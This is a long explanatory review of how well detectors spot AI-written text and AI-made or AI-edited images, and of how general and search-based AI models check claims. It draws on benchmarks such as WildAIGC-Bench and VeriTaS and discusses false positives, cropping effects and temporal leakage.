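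Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 81% of the texts with human ideas, but whether an edited text counts as AI prose depends partly on the definition. Desai and colleagues count any human text that a model has edited, even if the model changed only 2% of the words. Pangram's developers think a text needs more editing than that before their detector should label it AI-assisted, so the comparison doesn't score Pangram on these texts.

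### Detectors run on published newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed (some passages looked human-written and others AI-written). Together, the two labels covered 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller papers. They covered 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages.

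Russell and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate by running Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when ChatGPT was new. It flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, about 190 of the 17,059 flagged newspaper articles would be false alarms. Local weather reports may look more like AI text than New York Times opinion articles do, but the false-positive rate would have to be about 90 times higher to account for all the flagged articles.

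*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram's false-positive rate rises sharply when "mixed" counts as AI use. The check on old opinion articles counted it that way, so its 0.1% false-positive rate already includes articles wrongly labeled "mixed".

On 1,000 articles, GPTZero agreed with 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI-generated" ones. Russell and colleagues think this is mostly because the two detectors differ in how they treat texts that mix human and AI writing. Two members of the team work for Pangram Labs. The study doesn't estimate how many AI-written articles Pangram missed, so the true share could be higher than 9%.

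Smaller shares of flagged articles are harder to interpret. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) used a trained classifier on Turkish news and flagged 2% to 3% of each outlet's January 2026 articles. A false-positive rate of 2% would produce most of those flags. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) reduced the risk of false positives by counting an article as AI-written only if at least two of three detectors flagged it.

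These figures don't measure how much news is false, because newsrooms also use AI for accurate reports and people write hoaxes without it. *CrisisFake* (2026) adds the example of a disaster victim who uses a language model to translate a message. A platform that rejected all AI-written posts might suppress that message.

AI origin can still be a warning sign of false claims. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. They found no such claim in the other 59 AI-labelled articles, so the label alone doesn't show that an article is false. Some of the 41 may also have been largely accurate apart from one wrong date.

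### When machine style looks like falsehood

Detectors trained to judge truth can also mistake AI style for falsehood. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten detectors on true and fake celebrity news from GossipCop, together with fake articles by ChatGPT. These are the results for one of them, RoBERTa-Large:

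| Articles | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|
| True, by people | 81% |
| Fake, by people | 78% |
| Fake, by ChatGPT | 99.9% |
| True, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 24% |

The other nine detectors recognised between 31% and 58% of the paraphrased true articles as true. Every ChatGPT article in the training data was fake, so the detectors could use ChatGPT's style as a sign that an article was fake.

When Su and colleagues added paraphrased true articles to the training data, RoBERTa-Large recognised 91% of such articles in the test. It also detected 84% of the human-written fakes, up from 78%. The bias therefore came largely from the choice of training examples. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that detectors trained only on human-written articles can recognise machine-written fakes, but not the reverse. It recommends a smaller share of machine-written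 news in the training data than in the test data.

AI style can also make fake news harder to detect. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) cites evidence that misinformation may be harder to detect when a language model has written it. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewriting fake news in the style of reputable outlets lowered detectors' F1 by up to 38%. These results are compatible with Su and colleagues' findings if the detectors had learned to associate falsehood with sensational writing, since a fake story rewritten in a sober style would then look true.

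General-purpose models that judge truth without special training are sensitive to style too. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), rewriting articles in the style of unreliable sources made the models' confidence a poor guide to whether they were right, while rewriting them in a reliable style did little harm. The unreliable style may be unusual enough to cause mistakes on any task, not just judging truth.

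## How well do detectors work on fabricated images that circulate online?

GenImage and most similar collections take their images straight from the generator. Before a fabricated image spreads online, someone chooses it from several attempts, or alters a small part of a genuine photograph, and posts it with a caption. Other people then save, screenshot and repost it, and each copy may lose some fine detail. Researchers call such images "in the wild", but they collect them in very different ways, and detectors' scores depend heavily on the collection method.

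### Collecting images "in the wild"

AI images are easiest to find on accounts that openly post them. The AI images in ITW-SM come from such accounts and communities on several social platforms. WildRF and SynthWildX also contain images from social media, and those in SynthWildX come only from X. Collecting from accounts that openly post AI images gives researchers reliable labels with little work, and files that real platforms have compressed. But people who present their pictures as AI art are usually showing what a generator can do. Most of these pictures are probably generated entirely by AI rather than edited from real photos, and few had to pass as a record of a real event.

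RRDataset tests detectors on images that have been sent through real platforms, captured from a screen and photographed again. The correct label of each image was known beforehand, so any wrong answer was the detector's mistake. The test covers only these ways of degrading an image.

Other researchers look for images that people have already questioned. Deepfake-Eval-2024 combines images, video and audio from social media with items that users had submitted to a detection website, TrueMedia.org. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from news events and fact-checks instead. This method finds small edits that a search for AI art would rarely find, because an edit may be discovered only when a reporter locates the original photograph.

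Yu and colleagues ran the same ten visual detectors, which judge only from the picture and return a score, on five of these collections:

| Collection | Source of the AI images | AI images and photographs in the test | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildRF | Social networks | 925 and 909 | 85% |
| SynthWildX | X | 1,354 and 427 | 82% |
| ITW-SM | Accounts and communities that openly share AI images | 5,000 and 5,000 | 77% |
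| RRDataset | Images re-sent, captured from a screen or re-photographed | 25,500 and 25,491 | 71% |
| WildAIGC-Bench | News reports, fact-checks and related posts | 600 and 638 | 58% |

The WildRF average is slightly too high because two of the ten detectors had trained on other images from WildRF. Without those two, the average is 81%.

Re-sending and re-photographing mostly make detectors miss AI images. B-Free, the detector trained on photographs and their Stable Diffusion reconstructions, caught 93% of the AI images in WildRF but only 48% of those in RRDataset. Its false-positive rate was also lower, at 4% on RRDataset and 8% on WildRF. These results are consistent with copying removing a generator's traces, since the detector tends to classify an image without them as a photograph.

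### How WildAIGC-Bench finds and labels its images

Yu and colleagues use GPT, Gemini and Qwen models to run scheduled searches of news sites, fact-checks and social media posts for suspicious images. GPT then discards irrelevant images and drafts a record for each of the rest, with its source page, the claim it accompanied and the evidence that AI was involved.

Human reviewers check every record and accept an image as AI-made or AI-edited only if there is evidence about that particular image. The evidence can be a statement by its creator, a comparison with the original photograph, a generator's visible mark or a published investigation. The labels describe how the image was made rather than whether the story it illustrates is true, since a false story can use a genuine photograph.

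The images were chosen without using an AI-image detector. Using one would have biased the benchmark towards images that the detector could recognise or towards ones it could not.

The 600 AI images come from 487 web pages on 162 sites. Fact-checkers supplied many of them, including 131 from the American site Lead Stories. Some of the images are not deceptive, such as openly disclosed AI pictures from a Mango fashion campaign and genuine footage that someone sharpened with AI.

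The 638 photographs cover similar subjects to the AI images, from politics and war to sport, but come from far fewer sources. Two broadcasters, Australia's ABC and the American ABC News, supplied 59% of them. Professional news photographs are probably easier to recognise as genuine than shaky phone pictures of the same event, so false-positive rates may be higher on ordinary posts than in this test. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, was looking into how detectors handle pictures from the Iran war when the head of AI or Not, which sells a detector, told it in May 2026 that low image quality can contribute to false positives. AI or Not advertises 98.9% accuracy, a figure from its own test on an academic dataset.

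### Results for 24 systems

Besides the ten visual detectors, Yu and colleagues tested six specialist forensic models, which are vision-language models further trained to recognise AI-generated images, and eight general vision-language models. The general models received one image, without its source page, and an instruction to answer "real" or "fake" with a short reason.

| Group | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
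|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (average of 10) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Specialist forensic models (average of 6) | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General vision-language models (average of 8) | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |

The general models caught more AI images and also raised fewer false alarms. Individual systems vary a great deal within each group:

| System | Group | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
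|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General | 60% | 2% | 79.2% |
| Kimi K3 | General | 57% | 3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 41% | 2% | 69.4% |
| UniGenDet | Specialist | 45% | 10% | 67.7% |
| B-Free | Visual | 36% | 3% | 66.6% |
| OmniAID | Visual | 31% | 6% | 62.5% |
| PE-518 | Visual | 23% | 2% | 60.6% |
| FakeVLM | Specialist | 67% | 50% | 58.5% |
| PGC | Visual | 16% | 15% | 50.5% |

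Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest balanced accuracy, but it missed 240 of the 600 AI images. Its lead over Kimi K3 could easily be due to which web pages were sampled. FakeVLM has the highest recall of all 24 systems because it labels images fake so readily that it also flags half of the genuine photographs.

The general models might do better with more step-by-step reasoning, which Yu and colleagues turned off or kept to a minimum. Newer models might also do better, since Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an older generation than Gemini 4 Carbon, which did very well on AI-written text.

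All ten visual detectors scored lower on WildAIGC-Bench than their average on eight other benchmarks that contain both AI images and photographs. PE-518 had the highest average on those eight benchmarks and the second-largest drop. Yu and colleagues built it themselves by training a version of the Perception Encoder, the kind of encoder behind PE-SMP, on three large collections of AI images and photographs. Its balanced accuracy fell from an average of 95.0% on the other benchmarks to 60.6% on WildAIGC-Bench. Nearly all of the drop was in recall, which fell from 93% to 23%, while its false-positive rate stayed under 3%.

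PE-518's AUROC fell from 98.6% to 56.6%, which means it ranked AI images above photographs only slightly more often than chance. Lowering its threshold would not have fixed this. B-Free's AUROC fell less, from 92% to 75%.

New generators may well be one cause of these losses. B-Free misses most pictures from GPT-Image-2 even when the files are undamaged. But fact-checkers often can't say which generator made a picture, so nobody can sort the results by generator. Damage from online sharing is probably not the main cause for PE-518, because it still caught 82% of the AI images in RRDataset, where images were deliberately damaged.

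WildAIGC-Bench also changes the task by counting a genuine photograph as an AI image if someone has edited or sharpened it with AI. Most of the visual detectors learned from pictures that a model had generated or reconstructed as a whole. The general models had an advantage here because their instructions listed editing and enhancement as reasons to answer "fake".

The general models beat the visual detectors on these images, scoring 73%. Yu and colleagues did not run them on the other eight benchmarks, so their results don't show whether the general models' scores drop less than the detectors' when the images change. The general models might have scored 73% on GenImage too.

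### Small edits to genuine photographs

Yu and colleagues found the original photographs for 20 of the edited images and tested whether 24 systems accepted each original and flagged its edited version. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most systems accepted both images.

In one pair from China, the original photograph shows two vehicles parked in front of a shop, creating a fire hazard. Someone submitted an edited version without the vehicles as proof that the hazard had been cleared. No system judged both pictures correctly.

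| System | Pairs with both pictures judged correctly, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 |
| FakeVLM | 6 |
| DDA | 5 |
| B-Free | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 |
| PE-518 | 0 |

Random guessing on each picture would get five pairs right on average. Most of the systems did worse because they accept almost every picture, which is reasonable when a picture shows no sign of AI but useless for finding edits.

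B-Free's underlying score was higher for the edit than for the original in 13 of the 20 pairs, and three other visual detectors scored the edit higher in 14. A detector scoring at random would reach 14 or more about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the detectors responded to the edits at all. Even a real difference would be hard to use, because a fact-checker seldom has the original for comparison.

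One reason for the failures may be the way many detectors summarise a picture. An encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each. If a detector then averages the *N* patch vectors,

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ *v*ᵢ

and an edit shifts a share ρ of them by an amount *d*, the average shifts by only ρ*d*. If the looter that an AI tool added to the photograph of the Averley square covers 4% of the picture, any trace in those patches reaches the classifier at one twenty-fifth of its strength. This is a simplification, because encoders also pass information between patches.

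In *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this argument about generated images in general. They think the flaws that remain in these images are increasingly small and local, and that a vector for the whole picture mostly reflects what the picture shows. When they trained a classifier on photographs of cats and generated pictures of dogs, its accuracy dropped sharply on photographs of dogs and generated pictures of cats. Their detector compares each image's patches with patches from genuine photographs instead of averaging the image's patches together.

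Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because detectors can also use the traces that some editing models leave across the whole picture. These traces would be missing if the tool left the rest of the photograph unchanged, or if someone pasted the changed part back into the original. Compression on social media could also have erased them. Twenty pairs are too few to show which of these happens most.

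### Images that nearly every system misses

On 222 of the 600 AI images, or 37%, at least 18 of the 24 systems answered "real". Some of these are edits, but others are complete inventions, such as a tower that doesn't exist near the Taipei 101 skyscraper. Yu and colleagues give the number of wrong answers for several cases:

| Image | Systems that called it real, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Low-resolution footage in which AI filled in clear faces and clothing | 23 |
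| Australian ministers with luxury clothing and logos added | 22 |
| A bus added to a photograph of a flyover in Mumbai | 20 |
| An invented aerial view of a hospital in Jamaica after a hurricane | 16 |
| An invented historical photograph of a baby seat outside a car | 15 |

The enhanced footage shows why origin and truth need separate labels. A camera recorded a real event, but the faces are a model's estimate, and viewers could identify the wrong person from them.

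The groups of systems make partly different mistakes. All ten visual detectors missed 94 of the AI images, and Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 45 of those. B-Free caught 79 of the 240 that Gemini missed. If a fact-checker flagged every image that either Gemini or B-Free flagged, recall would rise from Gemini's 60% to 73%. The two systems raised 10 and 20 false alarms, so the combination would raise at most 30, a rate of under 5%. Its balanced accuracy would be at least 84%, five points better than the best single system.

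This pair looks good partly because it was picked from results on the same images, and most combinations help much less. Adding a visual detector to a general model typically raised both recall and the false-positive rate by 9 points, and balanced accuracy improved in only 35 of 80 combinations. A detector is worth adding only if it produces few false positives, as B-Free does.

### What cropping removes

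Of the 600 AI images, 126 came from a post or collage with other material around the picture. Yu and colleagues tested these both as found and cropped to the picture itself. The scores above are for the cropped versions.

Cropping raised recall by 5 points on average for the visual detectors and lowered it by 13 points for the general models. GPT-5.6 Sol lost the most, falling from 62% to 34%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 78% to 60%. To see why, Yu and colleagues noted what each crop had cut away:

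| What the crop removed | Images | Change in recall, general models | Change in recall, visual detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generator's mark or an AI label | 25 | −23 points | +4 points |
| Text about the claim | 44 | −11 points | +5 points |
| Both | 12 | −45 points | +6 points |
| Neither | 35 | +1 point | +5 points |
| Unclear | 10 | −6 points | +8 points |

The general models had evidently been using the marks and captions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered "fake" for a post about a train, citing the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Without the watermark, it accepted the picture as plausible news footage. Another post showed cricketers celebrating, and its caption said the scene was from the 2026 final. GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether the players had appeared together at that match. Without the caption, it accepted the pictures because the lighting looked natural.

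Reading a watermark is good practice, and human fact-checkers do it too. But a hoaxer can crop it out in seconds, so recall on cropped pictures better indicates how well a system would detect a determined hoaxer's images.

The test can't show whether a sensational caption would make the models reject a genuine photograph, because none of the 638 photographs comes with a surrounding post. A model that flags pictures because the story sounds wrong might well call the old flood photograph above the Averley dam report AI-generated, even though the photograph is genuine and only the story is false.

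Cropping seems to help visual detectors by preserving detail in the picture and removing what surrounds it. PE-518 shrinks every input to 518 by 518 pixels, so a picture that fills only part of a screenshot loses detail. PE-518 identified 13 of the 126 images in their original posts and 18 after cropping. When Yu and colleagues kept the posts at full size and only blurred the surroundings, it identified 16, which suggests that the surrounding text and buttons had also interfered with detection.

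Knowledge of the world still helps after an image is cropped. Kimi K3 flagged a fabricated picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, giving as reasons that the sign had survived the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 and that the letters and flames looked odd. GPT-5.6 Sol described the same picture as consistent with a real fire. For a picture of a flooded Disney World, Gemini 3.8 Flash's response pointed out that the layout didn't match the actual park. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but a visual detector can't make these checks, which a knowledgeable person would make.

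Some of this knowledge may come from coverage of the hoaxes themselves. The benchmark contains only images publicly documented as AI-made, and a general model's training data may include the articles that exposed them. Such articles made a difference when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact questioned chatbots about false claims that were circulating. Most said that an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real, but in some cases chatbots corrected such errors days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. The systems in WildAIGC-Bench had no links to follow, but they may have learned the answers for older images in training. Their recall on new images could be lower than 60%.

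Using only documented cases also affects how hard the images are to detect. It leaves out two groups whose relative sizes are unknown: fabrications that nobody managed to prove, which may be the most convincing, and crude ones that no fact-checker thought worth an article.

### Does PE-SMP's success on other collections carry over?

High scores for PE-SMP, a detector that compares a picture with reference points for photographs and generated pictures, seem to contradict these poor results. Guo and colleagues tested it on four "in the wild" collections (Chameleon, CommunityAI, SocialRF and WildRF), but not on WildAIGC-Bench. Its accuracy was between 95% and 98%, while most earlier detectors scored between 46% and 75% on the same collections.

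Other detectors also scored well on those collections but much worse on WildAIGC-Bench. In Yu and colleagues' tests, OmniAID reached 94% on Chameleon and 99% on WildRF, but 63% on WildAIGC-Bench. PE-518 scored 91% and 99% on the first two, and 61% on the third. All four of Guo and colleagues' collections come from creative communities and social media, where fully generated pictures are easy to find but edited news photographs are not.

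PE-518 resembles PE-SMP, but its failure doesn't mean that PE-SMP would fail too. PE-518 uses a smaller encoder, which Yu and colleagues retrained on detection data, and such retraining can make a detector worse on unfamiliar pictures. Guo and colleagues left PE-SMP's encoder unchanged and trained only the part that makes the decision. PE-SMP could therefore do better than 61% on pictures that a model generated from scratch.

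There is less reason for optimism about small edits. PE-SMP starts by averaging the vectors of all the patches in a picture, so the dilution that Zhang, Zhu and their co-workers describe could affect it. Its scores of 95% to 98% are good evidence of how well it detects AI pictures that people share as AI pictures, but very little evidence of how it would handle a photograph from which someone has removed two parked cars.

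### Watermark checks as a source of labels

Some companies mark their AI images when they make them so that the images can be identified later. SynthID, the best-known system, adds a signal that people can't see but a program can read. Google had added it to more than 20 billion pieces of AI-generated content since 2023, according to the company's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. OpenAI began adding it to its own images in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. That deepfake was a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell, and the watermark was still readable after people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared them on several platforms.

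Fact-checkers use these checks, and dataset creators copy the results into their labels. In WildAIGC-Bench, the evidence that the baby seat picture is fabricated includes a SynthID check published by Snopes, and the evidence against the Jamaican hospital picture includes another SynthID check.

A positive result should mean that a participating company's tool made or edited the image. A negative result means much less, because the image may come from a generator that doesn't add the watermark. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* reports that, according to Google, the watermark can't show whether AI created the whole image or only modified an existing one. A genuine photograph of the Averley flood could therefore carry the watermark if a local reporter had used a Google tool to brighten it.

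Detectors can also give false positives. On 7 October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone website where people can check whether content came from Google's AI or its partners' tools. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

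The politicians' word doesn't prove the detector was wrong, since an aide might have used an AI editing feature without mentioning it or without knowing it counted as AI. But Google's decision to change the tool suggests at least some of the results were mistakes. These five cases can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many genuine images the detector correctly passed.

Earlier problems arose when people asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to run the check. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) gave Gemini a photograph that the White House had doctored to make an arrested activist appear to be crying. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI, then called the picture authentic, and on a third attempt said that Google's AI had not made it. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, describes similar contradictions about a single video file and suspects that Gemini mixed up results within the same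 chat. In such cases, the watermark reader may have worked correctly while Gemini misreported its results.

Schenk writes for Lead Stories, which supplied more of WildAIGC-Bench's AI images than any other site, so the benchmark's largest source of AI images knows about false watermark results. A few labels may still rest on one, but this could not explain the low scores. If 30 of the 600 AI labels were wrong, a perfect system would still have a recall of 95%, while the visual detectors average 28%.

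All 24 systems called the same eight images real, though they are labelled as AI-generated. Wrong labels would matter more among these images than among the rest. The eight may be excellent fabrications, but genuine photographs with mistaken labels would produce the same result, so these images should be rechecked first. Yu and colleagues have kept the evidence for each label, which makes rechecking possible. An update to Google's detector doesn't correct results that other people have already copied.

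## Can general-purpose AI models check claims they have not seen before?

Most detectors use only a post's picture and words. Human fact-checkers look for evidence elsewhere, and vision-language models with web access can now do the same. Web access should help most with new claims, because a model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff. These models are also harder to test, because the verdict on a claim may be in the training data or the search results.

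### How a search-based checker works

Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024), in *DEFAME*, describe a typical system built around a vision-language model. To check the Averley dam report with the old flood photograph, DEFAME would go through six stages:

1. The model plans which searches to run.
2. The tools run them. DEFAME can search for text or pictures, find other pages with the same photograph, and estimate the country where someone took it.
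3. The model summarises the useful results.
4. It compares them with the claim.
5. It chooses a verdict. If the evidence is insufficient, it returns to the first stage, for up to three rounds.
6. It writes a short justification with links.

Braun and colleagues tested DEFAME on 300 claims from fact-checks published after GPT-4o's training data ended. DEFAME, using GPT-4o as its model, was 69.7% accurate, compared with 35.2% for GPT-4o without search. On AVeriTeC, an older benchmark of real text claims, DEFAME was 70.5% accurate and GPT-4o without search was 62.1% accurate. This gap is much smaller probably because GPT-4o's training data covered many of the older events, although the two sets of claims may also differ in difficulty.

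### Answers from training data and answers from the web

In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) looked for signs that a language model was judging claims from memory. They asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, then replaced people, places and dates with placeholders and asked again. The share of true claims that the model accepted fell from 42% to 13%. For example, it had accepted with high confidence that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, but it rejected the same claim about an unnamed rapper.

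Hiding names lowered overall accuracy only from 71% to 68%, because most of the claims are false and the model then rejected nearly all claims. Hiding names also removes information that any checker would need, so Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2 XL, whose training data ended in 2017. It accepted more true claims when names were hidden. This supports the memory explanation, but GPT-2 XL is a poor control because it was less accurate than a model that rejects every claim.

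Search can also leak the answer, most obviously by returning a fact-check of the claim. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) therefore removes results from more than 150 fact-checking sites. Later news reports can reveal how a story ended even if they never mention the claim. The paper's dataset, QuanTemp++, uses a search filter to exclude pages published after the claim.

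DEFAME also blocks major fact-checking sites and pages published after the claim. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* sets a looser limit for WebFC, its set of recent claims. It lets systems use anything published before the fact-check, including reports that appeared while the fact-checker was still investigating.

After removing fact-checking sites, Lu and Setiawan measured how much pages published after a claim help a model check it. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on AVeriTeC rose from 78% to 84% when it could read these later pages. Part of the gain came from having any evidence at all, since for 54% of the claims the researchers found nothing they could date to before the claim. Where earlier evidence existed, later pages added only 3.1 points. They made no difference on QuanTemp++, where few pages were dated after the claim.

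A web page can contain information newer than its publication date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to search for evidence from before a cutoff date on 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. One database of missile launches was dated 2017 but included launches up to 2023. A 2016 article did not itself reveal later information, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

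These percentages would probably be lower for a fact-checking system, which reads a few pages per claim rather than about a hundred. But QuanTemp++ uses the same kind of filter, and Lu and Setiawan's method would also count an updated page as early evidence, so their figures may not include all the leakage.

Models that search the web sometimes find the benchmark they are being tested on. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between results that only name the benchmark, pages from which its creators took a question, and pages that contain both the question and the correct answer. Having models search a saved copy of the web from before the claim was made would prevent all of these leaks, but few benchmarks have one.

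### How VeriTaS is built

Testing a model on claims newer than its training data limits how much it can answer from memory. The plan for XFacta was to keep adding recent posts for this reason, but *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that XFacta was last updated in August 2025. Its published posts end in April 2025, so none is newer than GPT-5.2's training data, which run to August 2025.

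Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process of building their benchmark, *VeriTaS*, so that they can add claims every quarter, which they promise to do until the end of 2028. It appeared in January 2026 and now has 25,000 claims, 1,000 for each quarter from the start of 2020 to March 2026. The claims come from 104 fact-checking organisations and are in 54 languages. Of these claims, 39% are in English, and the news agency AFP checked about a quarter. Many include images or videos.

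| Stage | What the program does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find fact-checks | Collects the machine-readable ClaimReview records | 398,000 fact-checks |
| 2. Check the publisher | Keeps members of two professional fact-checking networks | 335,000 |
| 3. Download the articles | Extracts the text and removes advertisements and menus | 208,000 |
| 4. Find the original posts | Follows links in the article to the post or an archived copy | 94,000 |
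| 5. Rewrite the claim | Has a language model state it clearly, without revealing the verdict | 72,000 claims |
| 6. Score the claim | Has four language models turn the fact-checker's verdict into scores | 36,000 |
| 7. Correct false claims | Has a language model write a true version of each | 17,000 corrected claims |

The numbers shrink partly because Rothermel and colleagues stopped processing once they had enough claims. The fourth stage also discards about half of the fact-checks it processes because the program can't retrieve the original post, so posts that disappeared without an archived copy are missing.

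The sixth stage replaces labels such as "half true" and "three Pinocchios" with scores from −1 to +1, where 0 means that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Authenticity records whether a picture or video is genuine, and context whether the post presents it correctly. Truth concerns the text, and completeness whether the text leaves out something that changes its meaning. The overall score, called integrity, is the lowest of the scores for context, truth and completeness. These are the scores that some posts about Averley might get:

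| Post | Authenticity | Context | Truth | Completeness | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flood report with a picture openly labelled as AI-made | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| False dam report with the old photograph from abroad | +1 | −1 | not scored | not scored | −1 |
| Genuine photograph and a true report of "record" flooding, which omits that records began last year | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

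VeriTaS doesn't count authenticity towards integrity, so a picture isn't treated as false news just because AI generated it. Scoring stops early if the context or truth score is clearly negative, because the claim has already failed.

For each score, GPT-5.2, a Gemini Pro model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick read the fact-checker's article and choose one of seven values. The program averages the four answers and discards the claim if the answers differ by more than 1. This is much easier for the models than checking the claim themselves, because the article already gives the verdict.

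Rothermel and colleagues reduced the integrity scores to three labels: negative, uncertain and positive. Human annotators who read the same articles agreed with these labels in 97.5% of 204 cases. This is convincing evidence that the models copied the verdicts correctly, although the researchers made the check easier by dropping some answers on which the annotators disagreed strongly. Llama 4 Maverick alone reached 97.1% on nearly the same claims, so using four models barely improved agreement.

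The authenticity labels are much less reliable. People and models agreed on the label for only 73% of 173 pictures and videos, partly because it is unclear how to label a staged scene or a genuine screenshot of a fake picture. A test of AI-image detectors should not rely on these labels without further checks.

### Why half of the claims are corrections

Only about 0.3% of the fact-checks yield a claim that is acceptable as it stands. To get equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable claims, Rothermel and colleagues had language models correct false claims while keeping their pictures. For example, "This photograph shows Averley after the dam burst" might become "This photograph shows a flood in Lorvik ten years ago".

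A checker might learn to recognise corrections by their style, since some are wordy or unnaturally precise. The fifth stage reduces this risk because the same language models also rewrite the false claims. GPT-5.2 was 71% accurate on 147 original true claims and 66% accurate on 300 corrected ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% and 84%. These models evidently gained nothing from the style of the corrections, but a detector trained on thousands of VeriTaS claims might still learn to use it.

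A corrected hoax is also an unusual kind of true claim, so results on VeriTaS don't show how often a checker would reject ordinary news. They reveal little about claims that fact-checkers could not settle, because only 94 of the 25,000 claims have an uncertain integrity label.

### Results on claims from early 2026

Rothermel and colleagues measure performance by mean squared error:

MSE = (1/*n*) Σ (*ŝ*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)²

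Here *n* is the number of claims, *ŝ*ᵢ is the model's integrity score for claim *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the correct score. If the correct score is −1, an answer of −1 adds 0 to the sum, −2/3 adds 0.11, 0 adds 1, and +1 adds 4. A model that always answers 0 has an error of about 1.

These are the results for the first quarter of 2026, after the training data of all the tested models had ended:

| Model | Error without search | Error with search | Three-class accuracy without search | Three-class accuracy with search |
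|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 62% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 81% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.887 | 0.318 | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 42% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.675 | 0.360 | 77% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 81% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 45% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.943 | 0.863 | 44% | 50% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error in both tests. Its error of 0.183 is equivalent to reversing one verdict in 22 and getting the rest exactly right. Its error was lower on claims with images, at 0.134, while videos were harder for almost every model.

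The ranking depends on the measure, though. Without search, Gemini 3 Flash gave the right class far more often than Claude, but its error was higher. Claude more often gave scores near the middle of the scale, which lowers accuracy but avoids the heavy penalty for a confident mistake. That seems sensible for a model that can't search.

Without search, most of the models also rejected claims far too often. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 0.05 on false claims but 1.21 on true ones, which is worse than answering 0 every time. With search, Claude's errors on true and false claims were about equal.

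Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the table, so these results don't show how well the best models of December 2026 check claims. Testing those models fairly will require more recent claims, because their training data may include the fact-checks from early 2026.

### What happens after the knowledge cutoff

Rothermel and colleagues also tested the models on 100 claims from each of the 25 quarters. Without search, the average error rose from roughly 0.6 for claims before a model's knowledge cutoff to more than 0.8 for claims after it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. Later claims more often include videos, but the error also rose on text-only claims, so videos can't fully explain the increase.

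With search, Claude's error was 0.305 over all 25 quarters, clearly worse than its 0.183 on the newest claims. This is unexpected, because there is no obvious reason why older claims should be harder to look up. Each figure comes from a single run, so the test needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact size of Claude's lead.

A recent date doesn't guarantee that a claim is new to the model. In a study by He and colleagues, six models each wrote fact-checks from memory for 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025. The researchers compared the evidence in these articles with the evidence human fact-checkers had used. Depending on the model, the evidence matched closely enough for 17% to 29% of the claims to count as answerable from older knowledge. One such claim was that an English town had cancelled its fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which happened in 2022. Another was that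 Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028, when he will be too young to serve.

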